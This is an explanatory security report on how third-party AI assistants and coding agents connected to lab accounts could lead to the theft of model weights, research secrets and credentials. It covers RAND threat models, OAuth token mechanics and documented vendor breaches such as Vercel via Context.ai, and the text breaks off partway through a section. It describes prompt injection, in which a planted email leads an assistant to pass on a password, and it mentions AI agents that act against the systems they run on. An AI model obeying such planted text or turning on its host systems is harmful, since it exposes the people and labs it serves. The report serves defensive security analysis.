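# Third-party AI integrations as a pathway for weight theft and lab compromise

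## What AI labs need to protect and how connected assistants get access

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do much of their work in online documents, chat channels and code-hosting sites run by other companies. Many employees connect AI tools to their accounts on these services, such as an assistant that summarises email or a program that helps write code. A third-party AI integration is any assistant, agent or AI-based service that an outside company runs and that connects to an organisation's accounts, files or code. Such a tool needs some of the employee's access to do its job, and the outside company often holds that access on its servers, so someone who breaks into that company may also get into the lab's accounts. Intruders reached the hosting company Vercel this way in spring 2026, through an AI tool connected to an employee's Google account (Trend Micro,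 *The Vercel Breach*, 2026).

How much a lab could lose from this kind of break-in depends on what the thief wants and where the lab stores it.

### Four things a thief might want

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds the file can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Those models are now old, but the difference in cost shows why someone would steal weights: a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's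 architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer can then neither restrict nor monitor what the thief does with the model.

A lab cannot recover weights once they are stolen. RAND knew of one leading model, possibly two, whose weights had leaked this way by 2024, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The size of the weights gives some protection, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes and a lab has a better chance of noticing or blocking a transfer that large.

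Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code, data recipes and results that would help a rival build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), expresses the value of better methods in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are a year behind needs roughly three times the computing power for the same result.

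Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only once someone has trained a model with it, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. The method can then improve every model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that obtained it before publication could have made any of its own language models far more usable.

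Some secrets give an advantage for only a few weeks and others perhaps for years, until other researchers discover them independently or something better replaces them. Once a rival learns a method, the lab cannot undo the leak and can only wait for the method to become outdated. Secrets are also small, and some of the most important ideas in the field fit into a short conversation, so an alarm for large transfers would miss them.

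Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that prove to a computer system that a person or program has permission to use it. According to Trend Micro's list of the credentials that developers commonly store on a hosting platform, a stolen database password exposes the data, a cloud key can give a thief control of a company's cloud account, and a code-hosting token lets a thief slip code into software that other people install. One project commonly holds 10 to 30 such settings.

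A lab can replace stolen credentials, though doing so can be disruptive. In May 2026, malicious code in a widely used software package reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company ended user sessions, issued new credentials and began replacing the certificates that mark its apps as genuine, which required Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials. In general, though, replacing a credential does not recover anything a thief copied while the old one still worked.

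A thief may also want to use an unreleased model without taking its weights, and a hijacked staff account could be enough to send it prompts. Part of the value of this access is financial. Okta, which sells login security, cites one organisation that was billed nearly $1 million after thieves used its AI access, and another that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key. An unreleased model may also have abilities that no public model has. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A thief with a working login to such a model could use it before outside defenders had seen it.

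The lab can end a thief's use of a model by closing the account or session, but the thief keeps the answers already received. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists access to unreleased models through an interface separately from its measures for protecting the weights. Only authorised staff get such access, and the company monitors and rate-limits their requests.

### The corporate and the research environment

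A lab's corporate environment consists of the laptops, email, chat, documents and code hosting that staff use every day. Its research environment consists of the computing clusters and storage where it trains models and keeps their weights. Most outside assistants connect to the corporate environment.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the research side. Researchers must request access to the storage that holds weights, more than one person must approve it, and it expires after a set time. The clusters block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved addresses, so a program inside cannot simply send a file to an outsider. By August 2026 OpenAI had begun to tighten these arrangements with network controls designed so that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This is the company's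 own account of its defences, and it deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops, from the second of its five security levels upwards.

If the separation works as described, an assistant connected to an employee's email has no direct route to the weights. But the same people work on both sides, and their credentials can link the two. A researcher may read email and start training runs from the same laptop. The lab may use single sign-on (SSO), where one login opens many systems. Someone may have pasted a cluster password into a chat message or left a key in a code repository. Such mistakes are common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved code changes) on the hosting site GitHub contain unprotected secrets.

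OpenAI says its approval system reduces the risk of compromised employee accounts, among other risks. A thief who hijacks one account cannot approve a new request alone. The system gives less protection if that account already has a permission that has not expired, in which case the lab depends on its other checks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find research secrets in Google Docs, the workplace tools Notion and Confluence, email attachments, chat logs, drafts of conference talks and abandoned code repositories. They doubt that any lab could isolate its secrets completely, since people need them to do their work. An assistant with access to a researcher's documents may therefore be able to read research secrets from its first day, even if it never connects to a training cluster.

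### One connection from start to finish

Suppose a researcher signs up for an assistant that summarises documents and chooses to connect it to her work Google account. Her browser leaves the vendor's site and opens a page that Google runs. If she has not yet signed in, Google asks for her password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone. She then sees a consent screen that names the app and lists the scopes it wants, meaning the things it would be allowed to do, such as reading mail or editing files. By accepting, she makes an OAuth grant, which is permission for an outside app to act on her account without receiving her password. OAuth is the technical standard behind many "connect your account" buttons.

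Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes what happens after the user accepts an app's request for access. The app receives a code from Google and trades it for two tokens, which are strings that prove the user approved access. The access token lets the app into the account but soon expires; Okta describes short-lived tokens that last from a few minutes to an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the app get new access tokens without asking the user again. An online vendor stores its customers' refresh tokens together on its own servers.

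The next morning the researcher asks the assistant to summarise a project plan. The vendor's server requests the file from Google, attaching the access token to the request. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, then sends the file to the vendor, where an AI model writes the summary. The scopes limit what the assistant can fetch. If they allow it to read all her files, it can open any of them, even when she hasn't asked a question.

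After a month she loses interest in the tool and stops opening it, but the grant stays in force. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a guide from a company that sells integration software, reports that Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months of inactivity. The vendor's use of the token counts as activity, though, and vendors have a good reason to keep using it, since an expired token annoys customers who still want the service. Nango, another integration company, advises developers to use each refresh token at least every few days so that it never reaches the six-month limit. Routine maintenance by a careful vendor can therefore keep a connection working long after the employee has forgotten it.

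She or her company's administrator can revoke the assistant's access. Google explained in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) that any request using a revoked token returns an error. Someone has to remember that the grant exists, though, and Trend Micro observes that organisations rarely audit these grants after first approving them. Changing her password may not end the access. Trend Micro writes that OAuth tokens survive password changes, but Unified.to reports that Google makes an exception for refresh tokens whose scopes include Gmail. Under that rule, a password change would disconnect an assistant that reads her mail but not one that reads only her files or calendar.

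Theft of a token is serious because the token takes the place of the researcher's password and second factor. She gave both at the start, and Google does not ask for them again each time the app fetches a file. Anyone with a valid token can often get the same access as the app, from a different computer and without her knowledge. The same is true of the session token that a website stores in her browser to keep her signed in. Okta describes a thief who reuses one as "effectively logged in to an LLM service without actually logging in". Some organisations block many such attempts by accepting requests only from known network addresses.

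Theft from a vendor can also be hard to spot, because the thief uses permissions the employee granted and the requests may resemble the tool's ordinary traffic. According to Trend Micro, many Google Workspace subscriptions keep logs of OAuth activity for only six months by default. A lab that learns of a theft later than that may be unable to tell which files the thief opened.

### What different integrations can touch

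Scopes and settings vary from one lab to another, but integrations fall into three broad kinds with rather different reach.

| Kind | Examples | What it can typically touch | What a thief might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace assistants | Email and document assistants, meeting note-takers | Mail, calendars, shared files, chat | Research plans and results; passwords that colleagues have sent each other |
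| Coding agents and editor extensions | Programs that suggest, edit or run code | Code repositories, files on the developer's machine, keys stored there | Training code; credentials for other systems |
| Background services | Model routers, analytics tools, login providers | Prompts and answers, usage records, keys, login sessions | The text of internal work; access to AI models; entry to other company systems |

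A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands, either on a developer's machine or in a hosted environment. On a laptop, it may not need an OAuth grant. Unless the lab confines it, it runs with the developer's permissions and can read the same files and use the same keys. It probably comes closest to the research environment of the tools in the table, since engineers often log in to clusters from the machines they write code on.

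Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant able to search a lab's whole codebase has broader access than any of its users, so its suggestions may reveal sensitive methods to employees who are not allowed to open the repositories that contain them. Their measures for withstanding leading state-backed hackers include a ban on code assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

Background services are easier to overlook because most employees never open them. A model router passes each prompt to one of several AI models, so it handles both the prompts and the API keys used to access and pay for those models. An analytics tool may collect records of who used each system and what they typed. Login providers have the widest reach, since other systems rely on them to confirm who someone is. Okta notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use a single sign-on gateway for all their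 services. A thief with a valid token from such a gateway may be able to open several products.

### Three ways to misuse a connection

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, tokens and keys from an infected computer, usually so they can be sold. Okta describes a market where sellers bundle the data from each machine into "logs", give some away to attract subscribers, and use software to pick out tokens for AI services. The infected computer may belong to a lab's employee or to someone at a vendor. Data stolen from a vendor can include access to many of its customers.

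A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a vendor, package or tool the target trusts, so even a lab with excellent security can suffer one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged attacks through software packages feasible even for amateurs, because most AI development relies on open-source code that is comparatively easy to tamper with. They thought amateurs would find it much harder to tamper with hardware, because that requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

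In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material an assistant will read, to make the assistant follow them instead of its user. The text might be in an incoming email, a shared document or a code comment. The attack can work because a language model receives both its user's request and that material as text, and it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. The attacker then needs no stolen password or token, because the assistant acts with the access the employee has already given it.

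## How a connected tool could lead to model weights: published threat models

A thief who steals a token or hijacks an assistant gets some of one employee's access, but needs several more steps to copy a model's weights. The usual starting point for studying those steps is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It is a threat model, meaning an account of who might attack, which routes they could take and how likely each route is to work.

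### Attack routes and security levels

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Vectors without such evidence qualified if most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

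The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with widely available security products, and they counted an attack as successful if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remained. A high rating for stolen passwords would therefore mean that a stolen password often helps, not that it is usually enough to steal a model. The ratings are rough because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors.

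Each class of attacker has a matching security level. The table lists the resources RAND assumed for each class and one measure from each level that is relevant to outside software.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation | A measure for outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Check a program's security reputation before adopting it |
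| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Have the security team review every new vendor |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Require suppliers' security to match the lab's own |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Allow only approved applications to run |
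| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Use only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams, without certification, and meant them to fit the safety policies that labs had begun to publish. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

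This scheme has no separate category for third-party AI integrations, and an attack through one would involve several categories. The supply-chain category covers the services an organisation uses (including chat and workspace software such as Slack), the outside code it builds into its own, and vendors such as GitHub that hold its information. The compromised-credentials category covers stolen passwords and tokens, as well as the use of one login to obtain others. A third category, for attacks specific to AI, includes prompts that cause a model to run harmful code.

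RAND left out prompt injection that does not lead to running code because it thought such attacks were less likely to form part of a weight theft. That excludes a case that matters for connected assistants, in which a planted email causes an assistant to search a mailbox and pass on a password without any code running.

The experts' views also varied much more on supply-chain attacks than on stolen credentials and ordinary hacking, so there is less agreement on the part of the threat model that involves vendors than on the part about using a stolen login.

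### Changes since 2024

The 2024 report covered only weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to research secrets, after a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. Their list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories, including leaks through coding assistants, which were not on the 2024 list.

The experts thought amateurs could use exposed credentials and badly configured systems as well as tampered software packages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the first two methods take little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as their greatest worry, above connected software. An adversary can gather it from people who talk too freely at conferences, or from people it recruits, pressures or plants.

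The new report also defines five security levels for secrets, in addition to the levels for weights. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. Strict protection of secrets is more disruptive because it restricts how people talk, travel and share documents. At level 5, staff would work on the most sensitive methods only in isolated buildings, possibly with living quarters on site, and could not use an email assistant run by an outside company there.

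For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which projects would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, and better sharing of information about incidents came second. Third, and most relevant to connected assistants, was a system of detailed permissions for AI agents, with rules on what each agent may access and a way to audit what it did.

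Two other items concern hardware that the highest security levels need. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it, ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant device for holding weights ranked eighth. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 had already agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, and RAND's report had called for tamper-resistant devices as a step towards SL5. Both were still on a list of work to do in July 2026, which suggests that SL5 remained some way off.

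Gekker and colleagues disclose conflicts of interest. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI labs, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents, and could gain if labs adopted the proposed permission systems. Independent reviewers checked the paper knowing about these interests. The disclosed interests relate to agent permissions but not to the hardware for weights, so the ranking of the permissions calls for more caution.

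The agenda also treats AI agents that act against the systems they run on as a separate class of attacker, which the 2024 threat model did not. A lab that gives an agent broad access has to consider what the agent might do on its own, as well as what a thief might do with it.

### Five premises between a vendor and the weights

Taken together, these threat models allow for a theft of weights that starts with a connected tool. The argument has five premises:

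1. A company whose tool connects to the lab suffers a break-in.
2. The access that company holds lets the thief into the lab's corporate environment.
3. Something in the corporate environment opens the research environment.
4. The thief can read the weights from there.
5. The thief copies them out before anyone notices.

All five conditions must hold for a thief to get the weights by this route, but someone who wants research secrets may need only the first two.

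**A break-in at the vendor.** This premise is the easiest of the five to accept, especially for a lab with dozens of connected tools. The SL2 and SL3 measures in the table would exclude many weak vendors, and large software companies may have bigger security teams than the labs they serve. But a review covers a vendor's security only at the time it is done, and the vendor has suppliers too. RAND mentions the 2022 breach of the login provider Okta, which came through one of Okta's vendors. A customer could have reviewed Okta thoroughly without looking at that vendor.

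Breaking into a vendor may not give a thief useful access to a particular lab's accounts. The system the thief reaches may hold no customer tokens, or the lab's token may cover only a calendar. A thief with thousands of victims to choose from may also never try to use the lab's access.

Narrow access can still lead further than its owner expected. RAND gives the example of the breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to Target's network to reach customer data. The comparison with an AI assistant is imperfect because the contractor could connect directly to the network, while a token for a document service gives access only to documents. How much further a thief could get depends on what employees have written in those documents.

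**From the corporate to the research environment.** A lab that meets SL2 requires anyone working with the weights, or with code that can access them, to use a hardware security key, which is a small physical device. The employee must use the key again for each action or after a short interval, such as 60 seconds. A token copied from a vendor's server cannot replace the key.

Malware on the employee's own computer is harder to stop, because it can record the employee logging in. RAND describes how attackers got into the password-manager company LastPass through out-of-date media software on an employee's personal computer. They captured the employee's password as the employee typed it and used it to reach sensitive company material. A coding agent or editor extension on an engineer's laptop could expose the lab to a similar attack. A meeting note-taker that runs entirely on its vendor's servers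 would give an attacker much less access.

Exceptions to the rules are another weak point. Several experts told RAND that even well-protected organisations give a few people emergency or administrative access that bypasses the normal checks, sometimes in legal or other departments with little technical expertise. Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert said that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks meant to have no connection to the internet. That figure makes perfect isolation doubtful, but it does not show that a thief with access to somebody's email could find and exploit such a gap.

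Whether a thief could read the weights depends heavily on whether the lab is at SL2 or SL3. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers in the lab's network if each copy has the same protections. A thief who hijacks one of these researchers' accounts might be able to open the weight file.

At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places. Staff use them only through software that runs or trains the model without handing over the file, so a thief with a researcher's account could misuse the model but could not simply copy the weights. RAND warns that badly designed software of this kind can still leak the weights through repeated use. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with any access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

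**Copying without detection.** A thief has to evade the lab's monitoring as well as move a large file. SL3 calls for automatic detection of unusual activity, and SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave. A cap is harder to set for a model that serves customers, because its servers must send out a lot of data all day. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and harmful.

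Research secrets lack most of these protections when they sit in documents, email or chat. The main obstacle for a thief with access to thousands of files is finding the few that matter and understanding them. A search function, or the connected assistant itself, would make those files easier to find.

### How long copying would take

Model weights are large, which helps the defender because they take longer to copy. If a model has 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and the lab stores each in one byte, the file is 1 terabyte. At 10 megabytes per second, copying it takes about 28 hours. At the same speed, 5 gigabytes of code takes a little over 8 minutes, and a short document describing a training method takes less than a second.

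A security team that reviewed unusual transfers once a day would have a fair chance of stopping the first copy but almost no chance of stopping the others. The thief could attract less attention by sending data at a tenth of the speed. Copying the weights would then take more than 11 days, which gives the lab longer to discover the break-in by other means, but copying the code would still take less than an hour and a half.

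These figures assume that the thief sends the file at its original size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could shorten the transfer considerably. A lab that relies on the size of its weights to slow theft should therefore allow for a smaller file than the one on its servers.

### A risk calculation with invented numbers

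The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the steps combine and do not estimate the risk at any real lab.

Suppose a lab has 50 integrations, each from a different vendor, and each vendor has a 1% chance of a serious break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that none occurs that year is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 39.5%. The table then treats entry to the research environment and access to readable weights as one step.

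| Step | Invented chance of this step | Chance of getting this far in a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 50 vendors suffers a break-in | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| The thief gets useful access to the corporate environment | 20% | about 8% |
| That access leads to readable weights in the research environment | 5% | about 0.4% |
| The thief copies the weights out unnoticed | 10% | about 0.04% |

With these inputs, the lab has about a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of losing its weights by this route. Its chance of exposing research secrets in the corporate environment is about 1 in 13, about 200 times higher. Over five years, the chances rise to about 0.2% for weights and 34% for secrets. The figure for secrets measures only exposure, since the thief might not recognise what is valuable.

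The result for weights depends heavily on guesses about the later steps. If the 5% were 50%, perhaps because engineers store valid cluster credentials in their documents, the risk to weights would be ten times higher and the risk to secrets would not change. Removing half the integrations would lower both risks. With 25 vendors, the yearly chance of exposing secrets would fall from about 8% to about 4.4%.

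The calculation also treats vendors as independent, and many are not. They may rent servers from the same cloud company, use the same login provider or build on the same open-source packages. Suppose the 50 tools fall into five groups of ten, and each group depends entirely on one shared supplier with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. The yearly chance of at least one break-in drops to about 4.9%, but each break-in exposes ten tools at once, so the average stays at 0.5 exposed tools per year. Each incident would be worse, because a thief with access through ten tools has more places to look for a useful password. The 20% and 5% in the table would therefore be too low.

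The later steps are also linked, because a skilled attacker is likely to do better at each. Suppose nine in ten thieves who reach the corporate environment cannot get any further. The tenth works for a capable state, has a 50% chance of reaching readable weights and can always copy them unnoticed. Averaged over all ten, the chances for the two steps are still 5% and 10%, as in the table. But because the same thief accounts for all the success at both steps, the yearly risk to weights is about 0.4% instead of 0.04%. Multiplying average chances can therefore badly understate the danger from the most capable attackers.

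RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two layers that trust the same single sign-on account give less protection than independent ones, because a thief who controls that account may get past both.

### Coding tools inside and outside the lab

A coding agent often has the same permissions as the engineer using it, so a thief who breaks into the company that makes the agent could get the lab's code and, in the worst case, a login to the research environment. The risk depends on how much labs use such tools and on who runs them.

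Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, Infobae reported that October. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. Banning AI coding tools would be very disruptive for a company that works this way, so it has to decide which tools to allow and where to run them.

When a lab runs its own coding agent on its own systems, as Anthropic can with Claude, no outside vendor needs to hold its code or tokens, which removes the usual first step of the attack. The agent may still install a package that someone has tampered with or read a file that contains planted instructions. It may also reveal restricted methods to employees who should not see them, a risk that grows if most of the company's code passes through it.

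A lab that uses an outside tool depends on the supplier's security and on who owns the supplier. The trade publication DevOps.com reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026. Any other AI lab whose engineers use the tool now gets it from a competitor. Whether xAI's researchers can see customers' code depends on what the tool stores, what the contracts allow and how SpaceX separates its businesses.

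RAND's threat model includes a related vector in which an investor or business partner uses its position to obtain legitimate access, for example by getting the organisation to adopt certain software. A takeover of the tool's vendor can have a similar effect without anyone at the lab making a new decision, because the tool keeps the permissions engineers gave it under the previous owner until somebody reviews them.

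## Breaches that spread from a software vendor to its customers

Attackers have repeatedly taken the first two steps towards a lab's weights against ordinary technology companies: breaking into a vendor, then entering a customer's systems. The best documented case is the Vercel breach, in which the intruder then read credentials belonging to Vercel's customers. Vercel and Context.ai, which made the AI tool involved, have each published an account.

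### From Context.ai to Vercel

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Individuals could sign up on their own and have AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) explains that the agents could also act in a user's other applications through a service run by another company.

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Starting at its second security level, RAND recommends requiring the security team to review every new vendor, but that rule helps only if the team knows the vendor exists.

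In March 2026 Context.ai found and shut out an intruder in its environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The company now believes the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some users of the suite. One of those tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which its staff use for email and documents.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's account on Vercel's platform. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and read customers' environment variables, which hold settings and credentials that a program loads when it runs.

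Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which restricted who could read its value afterwards. The attacker decrypted variables without that mark, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" whatever they contain. The protection was off by default, according to Trend Micro, so a database password counted as non-sensitive unless a developer had turned the protection on.

The most important step for an AI lab is how the attacker got from the employee's Workspace account into Vercel's systems, and it is also the least documented. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, described it as "a series of maneuvers," but Trend Micro points out that Vercel has not disclosed what they were. The attacker may have used single sign-on, found a password in an email or document, or gone through another connected tool. Without knowing which, a lab cannot tell whether the same method would get a thief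 from its staff email to its research clusters.

### Disclosure and closure

Vercel announced the breach on 19 April 2026. One customer said that OpenAI had alerted them on 10 April to a leaked key, and that the key existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report. If the report is right, the key had leaked at least nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

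Vercel described the victims as a "limited subset" of its customers and gave no number. It later found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the same incident, and a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to it. Vercel attributed the second group to malware or to attackers tricking people, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*. Rauch added that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that intelligence pointed to the spread of malware in search of valuable tokens. The attacker may therefore have held other stolen logins besides the Context.ai token.

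Many developers install free software that Vercel publishes, such as the web framework Next.js, so a thief who could alter it would have reached far more companies. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

Someone claiming to belong to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, posted on a criminal forum offering to sell what they said was Vercel's data. The seller listed about 580 employee records, source code and internal tokens. Nobody has verified the offer, and known members of the group denied involvement, so the listing is weak evidence of what the attacker took.

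Vercel last published findings on 23 April. On 16 October, 180 days after the first announcement, it declared its repairs complete and the incident closed.

### The infostealer theory

*Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, by the security company Hudson Rock, puts the start of the incident a month earlier, in February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had been looking for cheat scripts for the game Roblox. The malware copied a Google Workspace login and credentials for several developer services. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February and says that several research companies traced the breach to it.

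The link to the March intrusion is circumstantial. The timing fits, and the employee had access to important systems. Hudson Rock also stresses that its database contains no other infection at Context.ai, but the database can only include infections whose stolen data Hudson Rock has obtained, so it would not show an intruder who got in by phishing, for instance. Hudson Rock, which sells this kind of data, calls the connection "highly probable" and says that quick action on its records could have prevented the whole attack.

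Trend Micro lists an infostealer infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its evidence, but neither Context.ai's statement of 19 April nor Vercel's bulletin mentions one. The infection is best treated as a plausible theory from outside researchers. The later steps are better supported because the two breached companies reported them.

### Who was responsible

CyberScoop observed that Vercel and Context.ai each blame the other for part of the incident. Vercel traces it to the compromise of "a small, third-party AI tool". Context.ai says that Vercel was never its customer, that a Vercel employee chose "Allow All", and that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let one employee grant such broad access.

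The two accounts are compatible. Context.ai lost the token, and Vercel's settings made it useful to the attacker. Requiring an administrator to approve new apps could have stopped the grant in 2025. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attacker could do with the token, and a safer default for environment variables would have protected customers even after the attacker got inside.

Context.ai's response in March matters more for other companies that depend on vendors. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the AWS environment and the consumer product. It says it learned only on 19 April, from Vercel's information and its own further work, that the intruder had probably also taken tokens.

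Closing the servers did not disable any copied tokens, and the April statement does not mention revoking tokens in March. If Context.ai had warned every user of the suite that month, Vercel might have cut off the connection sooner. It is unclear whether that would have been soon enough, since Trend Micro also dates the first use of the token to March.

A lab could end up in Vercel's position even if its security team was careful. The vendor would have no contract with the lab and no contact there except the email address of an employee who once tried a free product. Vercel thought the attack on the Context.ai app might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. Neither company has published a list of those affected.

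### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

An earlier theft of tokens affected many more organisations. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass details to their sales teams. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at other services, most importantly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 26 August 2025 that an attacker had used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

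The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords and keys for AWS and for the data-storage company Snowflake. Sales and support records can contain credentials because customers paste them into messages when they ask for help.

Google soon widened its warning because the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, so companies that had thought of Drift as a Salesforce add-on had to check everything else they had connected to it.

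Mandiant, the incident-response company that Google owns, investigated the cause for Salesloft and found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker later got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft therefore had about five months to discover the intrusion before customers lost any data, and customers had no sign during that time that anything was wrong.

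The human-resources software company Workday, a Drift customer, learned of the problem on 23 August, 15 days after the thefts began. It disconnected Drift, cancelled the app's tokens and started to check which of its own vendors used Drift, since a token stolen from one of them could have exposed Workday's information too.

### Snowflake's customers, 2024

In 2024, attackers stole data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses large data sets for other companies. In a June 2024 report, Mandiant traced every incident it had handled to stolen customer logins and found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The thefts are still often grouped with vendor breaches. By the time of the report, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed.

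Infostealer malware had stolen most of the logins, some of them years earlier. At least 79.7% of the accounts the attacker used had appeared in earlier credential leaks, and the oldest infection dated from November 2020. The stolen passwords were enough to log in because nobody had changed them and the accounts did not require a second factor.

Mandiant found that in several cases the malware had infected a computer that a contractor also used for games and pirated software. A contractor may work for several clients, so one infected laptop can hold logins to several companies. If Hudson Rock is right about the Roblox scripts, something very similar happened at Context.ai two years later. Snowflake's customers could have stopped a thief by requiring a second factor at login, but the attacker in the Vercel case had no further login to pass.

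### The disclosures of 2026

In April 2026, a breach at Anodot, which makes software for spotting anomalies in business data, also spread to customers. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine companies serving AI developers that reported incidents in October 2026, and added three more by 3 November. Both work for Wiz, a cloud security company that sells protection against such attacks.

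Read and McCarthy found that the attackers in the publicly reported incidents went after stored environment variables, especially keys for AI services. Using or reselling such stolen access is called LLMjacking. The researchers found no single flaw or shared supplier behind all the incidents. They also could not tell how many attackers were involved, and several companies had released few details.

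**Northflank and Trigger.dev.** Northflank hosts applications for developers. Its engineers began reviewing an alert from Wiz at 11:44 UTC on 30 October, and within two hours the company told customers to replace their environment variables. Minutes later it told them to assume an attacker had decrypted every variable. By mid-afternoon several users had confirmed that somebody was using their AI keys, according to Northflank's *Status Page* (2026). The notice doesn't give the cause or the number of customers affected.

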